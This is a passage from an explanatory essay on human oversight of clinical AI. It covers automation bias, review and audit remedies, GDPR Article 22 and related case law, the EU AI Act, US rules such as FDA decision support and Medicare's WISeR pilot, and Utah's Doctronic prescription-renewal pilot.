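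The point about a single reviewer is particularly hard to answer because more time would not help her see patterns across patients. If the sepsis software does worse for older women from one ethnic minority, a doctor who sees two such patients a month cannot detect the pattern. Abulibdeh and colleagues would replace routine review with clinical discussions in which the AI's output is one input among several, community-owned bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability for the organisations that design and deploy the software. A community body could act on the pattern if somebody gave it the data. The discussions would do less to reduce workload, since they need the same clinicians' time.

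The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that a growing body of research shows clinicians are poorly prepared to oversee medical AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price proposes that regulators and hospitals should, for now, give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and continuing support. In the longer term, Price wants developers to test AI as an independent tool with minimal oversight from clinicians, so that it can work where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of its work.

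Price's proposal at least tests the software under the conditions in which many hospitals will use it. If a sepsis alert is safe only when an expert has 20 minutes to check it, a trial that gives experts that time will make it look safer than it is on a busy ward. But the audits also need skilled staff. Price notes that smaller and poorer hospitals often lack the people and equipment to test AI locally, so someone else would have to audit it for them.

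### Remedies at the point of review

A doctor who gives her own reading before she sees the software's has something to compare it with. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The method may therefore raise both the share of AI errors that reviewers correct and the share of right answers that they change to wrong ones. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did no better when they gave their opinion before the AI gave its own.

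It also takes longer. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests a quicker version for software that drafts consultation notes, in which clinicians write their own brief note in about one case in 20 before reading the AI's. At 60 outputs per shift, that would be three. This is practical advice that no trial has tested, but it might reveal what the software regularly leaves out, and it would give clinicians some practice.

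Another remedy is a prompt that makes the doctor type a reason before she can continue. The best evidence that such prompts change behaviour comes from prescribing without AI. In a randomised trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016), clinicians who prescribed antibiotics for infections that don't need them had to write a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Unnecessary prescribing fell seven percentage points more than it did without the prompt. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to make people think about AI advice, such as having them decide before they saw it or wait for it. They report that these methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. The 199 participants were choosing ingredients for meals, not treating patients, and they rated the most effective designs worst.

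If the doctor has to give a reason for overriding the sepsis alert but can accept it with one click, the design pushes her towards accepting it. Asking for a reason either way would be fairer, but a doctor who must type 60 reasons in a shift will soon just type "agree". Hospitals would do better to ask for reasons only when an output could cause serious harm.

The software could also send only uncertain cases to a person. If it sent the six least certain of the 60, the doctor could spend 20 minutes on each in the same two hours. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system for prostate scans that works this way and also lets users send a case to a radiologist, for instance when the image is poor. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained a system to choose between an AI's reading and a clinician's. On stored British mammograms, it produced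 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Since the readings already existed, the study could not show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the hard cases.

This remedy depends on the software assigning low confidence to predictions that are likely to be wrong, and image models tend to be overconfident. A sepsis model trained on few surgical patients may assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about Mr Hale, in which case nobody will review it. A hospital can reduce this risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

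Explanations have so far helped less than hoped, as in the trial of 457 clinicians described earlier. The Regulatory Review reports that clinicians often fail to spot flawed or biased models, even with tools meant to reveal the flaws. Evans (2026) notes that a satisfying explanation can lead clinicians to trust a wrong prediction. The studies as a whole are inconclusive. Some clinicians care more about evidence that a tool benefits patients than about explanations.

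Clinicians may want a different kind of explanation. Those in Mingels and Penders's study cared less about technical transparency than about how to use and act on an output, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. In Singapore, staff distrusted the surgical tool partly because they couldn't see what went into it. A list of the sepsis alert's inputs might be more useful than an account of the model's reasoning. If the list showed that the latest blood result was 14 hours old, the doctor would know what to check first.

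### Audits and the power to switch off

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight checks single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, a radiologist corrects the report for one patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in performance over time. An audit usually comes too late to help the patient whose case it examines, but it can reveal problems that no single reviewer would see.

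An audit has to sample enough outputs to detect a change in the software's error rate. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, auditors who check 200 random outputs should find about four errors instead of two. But about 24% of the time they will find two or fewer by chance, and the hospital may conclude that nothing has changed. With 2,000 outputs, the difference between 20 errors and 40 would be hard to miss. At two minutes per output, that audit takes about 67 hours, which is a lot for one doctor but manageable for a large hospital a few times a year. Auditors also need to know the right answers. They can't count the cancers in X-rays that the software filed as normal until they have followed up the patients or had somebody reread the films.

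A hospital could audit its reviewers too, by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons. The hospital would need safeguards to keep the planted errors from affecting patients.

Audits achieve little unless somebody can act on them. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says that the staff who oversee a system need the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the arrival of Covid-19 patients was setting off spurious ones. A doctor could have dismissed individual alerts, but only the hospital could stop them altogether. This is a single case and not a trial,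 though it would be hard to justify a trial that prevented staff from switching off a failing system.

The decision is easier if the hospital has set a stopping rule before launch, such as pausing the alerts if fewer than one in ten are right for two weeks. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* develops a checklist for Britain's National Health Service and applies it retrospectively to two AI deployments. At launch, procurement and information governance were more complete than staff readiness, local validation, and monitoring and stopping rules. The study also found that staff often lacked a clear way to raise a disagreement with the AI. Two deployments are too few to generalise from, and the researchers did not formally test whether different assessors would give the same ratings.

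### Oversight after launch

Clinical AI can get worse even when the software stays the same, because patients, equipment and medical practice change. Even so, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments in which none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies. Yesil also assumes that oversight was absent wherever it wasn't reported, but some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention.

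Better-documented evidence suggests the problem is real, though perhaps less extreme. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of US hospitals were using AI-enabled imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Practice may have improved since.

Errors can also go unreported even when staff notice them. Price explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that somebody might report an obvious injury to the US Food and Drug Administration, but regular reporting doesn't cover many other problems, such as worse performance for one group of patients. Hospitals also have no obvious way to share what they learn. If Mr Hale's hospital finds that its sepsis alert misfires after lung surgery and changes the threshold, another hospital with the same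 software may keep giving such patients fluid they don't need.

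## The right to a human decision in law

Hospitals can choose how much time and authority to give the people who check software, but for some decisions the law requires a person to take part. Privacy laws in Europe and elsewhere limit decisions that software makes alone. AI and medical device laws put duties on the companies that make clinical software and the hospitals that use it. Some US states reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals.

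Suppose the hospital had refused Mr Hale the lung surgery he wanted. An outside company's software scored his surgical risk at 74 out of 100, and the hospital's surgical committee has turned down 194 of the last 200 patients who scored above 70. He has to settle for radiotherapy, which gives him a lower chance of living for five years. It is debatable whether a person made the decision to refuse surgery, and the answer matters a great deal under EU law.

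### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that this is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

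Article 22 therefore applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effect is serious enough. Refusing cancer surgery easily meets the last condition. Software that files Mrs Dunn's X-ray as normal is a less obvious case. Missing her cancer would affect her significantly, but she might never learn that there had been a decision to contest. Some ventilators adjust a patient's breathing support by themselves within limits that a clinician sets. It seems more sensible to treat the clinician's choice of limits as the decision, although on a literal reading each adjustment could be one.

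Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court expects a law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same minimum. A patient can therefore ask for human intervention even after software has lawfully made a decision alone.

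Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for solely automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive data. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data but lists ten exceptions. Hospitals usually rely on the one for diagnosis and care, which does not require the patient's consent under data protection law. That exception is not enough for a solely automated decision, which may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. The hospital can therefore use Mr Hale's lung tests to treat him without his consent to the data use, but it cannot rely on the same exception to let software alone refuse him surgery.

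Consent is also hard to rely on, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given. If Mr Hale can be considered for surgery only by agreeing to let software decide, he has little real choice. The hospital would probably have to let him choose a decision by a doctor instead.

The rule can produce odd results in an emergency. An unconscious patient with sepsis can't consent. Protecting her life is one of the ten exceptions for using health data, but Article 22(4) doesn't allow automated decisions on that basis either. A hospital that wanted software to start her treatment before a clinician arrived would need a specific law, even if waiting was more dangerous. The GDPR's preamble gives online credit applications and recruitment as examples, and delay is rarely fatal in either.

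### When a score is the decision

A hospital might answer that Article 22 doesn't apply to Mr Hale because the committee made the decision and the software only produced a number. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold lenders scores for how likely people were to repay their loans, made a similar argument. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

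The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The difficult question was whether a score could count as a decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that the scores were produced automatically or that Article 22 covers credit refusals.

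The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA hadn't decided anything. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Splitting the work between two companies would have let both avoid Article 22.

The committee followed the type of score Mr Hale received in 97% of cases, which looks like the "almost all" in SCHUFA. He may also face the same gap in legal protection, since the company understands the model and the committee doesn't. But SCHUFA was about credit, and it is unsettled how far the ruling extends to clinical scores.

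SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data, which made it a "controller" with its own duties under the GDPR. A company that sells software to a hospital, however, often handles patients' data only on the hospital's instructions. The hospital is then responsible for both the score and the refusal, so Mr Hale knows whom to ask, and the Court's argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker. He would still argue that the hospital's own decision was solely automated in practice.

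A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the committee relied on the score. Patients with high scores tend to have weak hearts and damaged lungs, and experienced surgeons might have turned most of them down anyway. The hospital could find out by asking the committee to judge the same kinds of patients without seeing the score. If the committee would have refused 150 of the 200 but refuses 194 when it sees the score, the software changes the outcome for at least 44 people. If the committee would have refused about 194 either way, the software has little influence.

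Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, token human review does not take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A committee would probably meet this standard if it examined Mr Hale's scans and lung tests, spoke to his doctor and could realistically have said yes, but it would not if it looked only at whether the score was above 70.

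### The right to an explanation

Mr Hale may also want to know why he scored 74. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars long disagreed about whether this meant describing the system in general or explaining the individual result. The Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated them a poor risk.

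The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

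A useful explanation for Mr Hale might be that his lung function, at 52% of the expected value, raised his score the most, and that at 65% he would have scored 66. If he had a chest infection on the day of the test, he would then know to ask to repeat the test. Such an explanation is harder to give for a model that works from images, since it wouldn't help him to know that darker pixels would have changed his score.

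This right depends on the decision being automated. Article 15 guarantees information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, but it is unclear how much it guarantees for other decisions. If the committee genuinely decides, Mr Hale may have a weaker claim to an explanation of the score, even though the score influenced the committee. He can still ask the doctors for their reasons, but their reasons may not explain why the software rated him so badly.

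### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 still applied in its original form in December 2026, though the EU was considering changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the proposal as a move away from the general ban. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) made a similar objection.

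The member states pushed back. An April note from their rotating presidency, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The compromise would clarify the exception for contracts, so that an organisation could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. A draft report by two European Parliament committees also largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

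The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and negotiations can begin only after that. The change to the contract exception would probably matter more to banks than to hospitals, because a hospital that used health data would still need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

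### Automated decisions in other countries

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later loosened its version. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Software may now make most significant decisions alone if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and the extent of profiling is relevant to whether the involvement was meaningful.

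But the UK kept a stricter rule for health data. A solely automated decision that relies even partly on health data needs either the patient's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and either a contractual need or legal authority. A British hospital that followed Mr Hale's score automatically would therefore be in much the same position as one in the EU. The main change is that the government can now make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

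The table compares these rules with those in China, Brazil and South Korea.

| Place | May software make a significant decision alone? | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Only under an exception, with stricter limits for health data | Human intervention, a chance to contest, an explanation |
| UK | Yes, with safeguards, but only under narrow conditions for health data | Human intervention, a chance to contest, information about the decision |
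| China | Yes, unless the person refuses | An explanation, and a decision that isn't solely automated |
| Brazil | Yes | A review, and information about the criteria |
| South Korea | Yes, unless the person validly refuses | An explanation or review, and in some cases a human decision |

In China, Brazil and South Korea, patients have to invoke the right themselves, so it is of little use to somebody who doesn't know that software made the decision. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021), a person has the right to an explanation and the right to refuse the decision only if it has a major influence on their rights and interests.

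Brazil's law doesn't require a person to carry out the review. Congress voted in 2019 to add that requirement, but the president vetoed it. A hospital could in principle have a second program check the first. That might catch a data entry error in Mr Hale's file, but it wouldn't give him a chance to explain to a doctor why his score was wrong.

Since March 2024, people in South Korea have had the right to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. The organisation then generally has to stop applying the decision or have a person decide again. But the right to refuse doesn't apply if the organisation relied on consent, a contract or a specific law. A patient who signed a broad consent form on admission might therefore only be able to ask for an explanation or review.

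The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about healthcare and other important services, with compliance due from January 2027. Under these rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to a legal definition of meaningful control. However, California's privacy law exempts medical records covered by the main federal health privacy law, so the rules will not apply to most hospital decisions.

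### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates software according to its risk and treats most AI that diagnoses illness or guides treatment as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also expects them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone probably won't protect them much, since wrong suggestions badly misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

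Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. The article doesn't list time among the things overseers need, though a doctor with 60 outputs to review in a shift could argue that she lacks the necessary support.

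Neither article requires a person to approve each output. A hospital that let software book CT scans could comply if a trained radiographer watched the list and could cancel a scan or turn the software off. The AI Act therefore permits a human on the loop. But the hospital must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which may prohibit the same arrangement if nobody meaningfully decides before the patient is affected.

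These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May, after failing to agree the month before, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. Parliament approved the text on 16 June in European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it became law in July. The starting date depends on why the system is high-risk:

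- For AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, which includes most diagnostic software, the duties start on 2 August 2028.
- For uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, they start on 2 December 2027.

This difference also affects patients' rights. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but only for uses the Act lists separately. A patient whom triage software puts at the back of the queue could ask for one. Mr Hale probably couldn't if the software that scored him is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The rules for devices may change again, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed applying the AI Act's requirements to them only indirectly, through device law.

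South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, including AI in medical devices. The government promised a grace period before it imposes fines.

### The US test for decision support

American device law also relies on the clinician, but for a different purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

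1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Mrs Dunn's X-ray software fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how well its results are explained. A program that listed treatments for her cancer, with the guideline behind each one and the facts it used from her record, could be exempt. It wouldn't be exempt if it advised Mrs Dunn directly, because she isn't a health professional.

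In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies the test. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. But it still regards software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alerts, as failing the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

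The fourth condition concerns what the software allows a doctor to do, but it doesn't require her to do it, and it gives patients no right to a human decision. The exemption also rests on the FDA's expectation, quoted in The Regulatory Review, that clinicians will "apply their own judgment when making final decisions". The evidence on automation bias calls that expectation into question. Software can avoid the FDA's checks because a doctor is able to catch its mistakes, even if few doctors do.

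The test gives developers that want to avoid FDA review a reason to show their sources and the patient data they used, which clinicians say they want. The exemption would be easier to defend if developers also had to show that typical users notice errors when they have this information.

### Decisions reserved for licensed people

Some laws name who must decide, which avoids arguments about how much a person relied on software. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may deny, delay or change care on that ground, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have also passed laws restricting the use of AI to deny coverage.

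California's restriction still lets insurers use software to approve requests. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while the insurer usually bears the cost of a wrong approval. The law's reach is limited because many large US employers pay for their workers' healthcare themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

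Illinois has gone further for psychotherapy. Since August 2025, nobody there may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for paperwork and, with the client's written consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

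The Illinois law protects people from chatbots that pose as therapists, but it may leave some without help. Somebody on a four-month waiting list can't legally turn to an AI therapist, even if trials show that it works. The law exempts self-help materials and probably doesn't cover general chatbots that don't advertise therapy. People may therefore confide in products that nobody designed or tested for therapy.

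China's 2022 national rules for online care bar AI from impersonating or replacing a doctor and require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription. They also strictly forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically. Read literally, the ban might cover a draft that a doctor then approves, which most other countries would treat as ordinary decision support. Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach by letting AI renew some prescriptions.

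A law that names who must make the decision is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a licensed person signed, but it doesn't ensure that the person thought about the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If the figure is right, licensed physicians denied the claims but can have read few, if any, of the patients' files. California's requirement to consider individual circumstances is meant to prevent this, and insurers' records of how long reviewers spent on each claim would be good evidence of whether it does.

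### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its traditional form has rarely required prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the pilot, technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as certain skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee operations.

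Suppose a 72-year-old woman in Ohio has severe back pain, and her doctor recommends a steroid injection near the spine, another treatment on the list. The company's software compares the request with Medicare's coverage rules. It can help approve the request quickly, but only a licensed clinician can refuse it. Her doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes. He can also treat her without prior authorisation, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

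Formally, a refusal decides only who pays. The doctor can still recommend the injection, and the woman can still accept it. But if she can't afford it, the refusal determines her care as surely as a doctor's refusal would. A law that protected only "medical decisions" might not cover this kind of refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR would be more likely to cover it, because its protection depends on how seriously a decision affects the person.

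Medicare's WISeR pilot formally satisfies the demand for a human decision, but this may not be enough. The software helps determine which requests a clinician looks at closely, so the clinician may come to expect that those requests should be refused. The clinician also works for a company that receives a share of the money Medicare saves when the company averts care judged wasteful. Medicare says it will audit the companies and adjust their payments for the quality of their work, but even a reviewer with plenty of time and knowledge could be under pressure to refuse requests. State laws are unlikely to help. Texas is in the pilot and restricts automated denials, but state insurance rules generally don't bind traditional Medicare.

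There is a serious argument for the pilot, because some of these treatments do little for many of the patients who get them, and an unnecessary operation can injure someone as well as waste money. Doctors who are paid for each procedure also have a financial incentive to do more of them. A neutral reviewer could protect patients from both problems, but WISeR's reviewers are not neutral because they have a financial incentive to deny treatment.

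The right to contest a refusal is a weak safeguard when few people use it. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the health research group KFF found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of denied requests in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials that were appealed. People probably appeal the cases they are most likely to win, so the other denials were probably wrong less often. But many patients who would have won probably never appealed, and for them only the clinician who made the first decision could have corrected the software.

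## Delegation: systems allowed to act without a clinician

Some medical software has acted without a clinician's approval for years. An automated insulin pump reads a person's blood sugar from a sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose itself. Brown and colleagues (2019) tested one in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. The pump raised the share of time users' blood sugar was in the target range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. No clinician could approve a dose every five minutes, so few people object to the pump setting doses itself. Delegation is more controversial when software takes over a job that clinicians do now.

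### Eye screening and normal X-rays

In 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes. Using only these photographs, the software refers the patient to an eye specialist if the result is positive or the photographs are too poor to read. Otherwise, it advises another screening in 12 months. People who are pregnant or already have certain eye problems are not supposed to use it. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance for the system.

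In the trial behind the clearance, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that the software caught 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Its main benefit may be that more people get screened. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes, and everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since the AI group could have the exam at their usual diabetes clinic. Results for one product don't carry over to others. When Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans, the share of disease they caught ranged from 51% to 86%.

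ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The software issues the report when it has high confidence that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal, and all other X-rays go to a radiologist. No liability rule applies specifically to ChestLink, so an injured patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

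Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran the ChestLink software on stored films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It would have filed 130 as normal, but ten of those were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had missed about 28% of all the abnormal films, so the software compares well with ordinary practice, although many of the missed abnormalities were probably minor. But it would have removed fewer than one film in ten from radiologists' workload. Because the study used stored films, it could not show what happens to patients when no radiologist reads their films.

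### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has gone further by letting software authorise a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the relevant regulator agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although the title still says "Draft". Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

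A patient creates an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software reads the photograph and checks it against Surescripts, a national prescription database. She then answers questions about why she takes the drug, whether it works, and any side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4 per renewal.

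The agreement lets the software renew 192 listed items, including vitamin E, aspirin, antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients can renew each drug only a limited number of times before they have to see a clinician, in person or by video.

The software must hand a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the case is complex or outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to Doctronic's doctors.

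The agreement reduces human review in three steps. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The software therefore starts at A2 on the five-level scale and moves to A3.

The agreement counts patients in total, but Medical Economics reports that Doctronic applies the limit of 250 to each class of drug. There are nine classes, so doctors would check at least 2,250 decisions in advance. That is a much stronger safeguard, though 250 per class is still a small number for detecting rare errors. Software that made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals would have about a 5% chance of making none in 250. The agreement also lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the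 software, but doesn't set a required score.

Before the software discusses a prescription, Doctronic must tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, who runs it, exactly how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before continuing. The agreement waives no privacy law, and it bars Doctronic from selling patients' data or using it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even with names removed. But it excuses the AI service from the usual duty of telehealth providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, so a patient who suspects a mistake may find it harder to get evidence.

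### Liability for a bad renewal

A doctor can be the named prescriber on Doctronic's renewals without having looked at them. Utah has agreed not to discipline a doctor for this, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or with another provider about the case. This is almost the reverse of the moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for the machine. It is fair to the doctor, who can't answer for a decision he or she had no part in, but it means nobody's licence is at risk if the software renews the wrong drug.

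Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service could still obstruct claims. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the limit for renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

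It is unclear whether Doctronic made these changes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article that Jaiswal and colleagues published in JAMA Internal Medicine on 31 August still described terms that capped damages, denied any doctor–patient relationship and required patients to use individual arbitration instead of the courts.

### The medical board's call for suspension

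On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that even a refill that looks trivial requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing, the drug may have stopped working, or it may now interact with another drug. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

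The next day, the state refused to halt the pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the software asks the questions a doctor would ask, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) points out that the letter did not give those professionals' overall conclusions. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot.

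Doctors were approving every renewal, which was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week. But this doesn't answer the board's main objection, which is about what happens when doctors stop doing so. However, the board described an ideal refill process. In many practices, a clinician who may not know the patient works through a queue of requests, giving each little review. Software that asks every patient about side effects might do better.

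*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the five-member board overseeing Utah's programme consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that he isn't against AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals.

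### What the software does not know

Suppose Mrs Dunn lives in Utah, takes amlodipine for high blood pressure and has lost 12 kilograms during her cancer treatment. Her hospital record shows that her blood pressure is now too low, but Surescripts shows only that she collected her tablets on time. The software will ask about side effects, but if she blames her dizziness on the cancer treatment and doesn't mention it, the software may renew a drug that could make her faint.

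The office's memo considers three ways to deal with such gaps:

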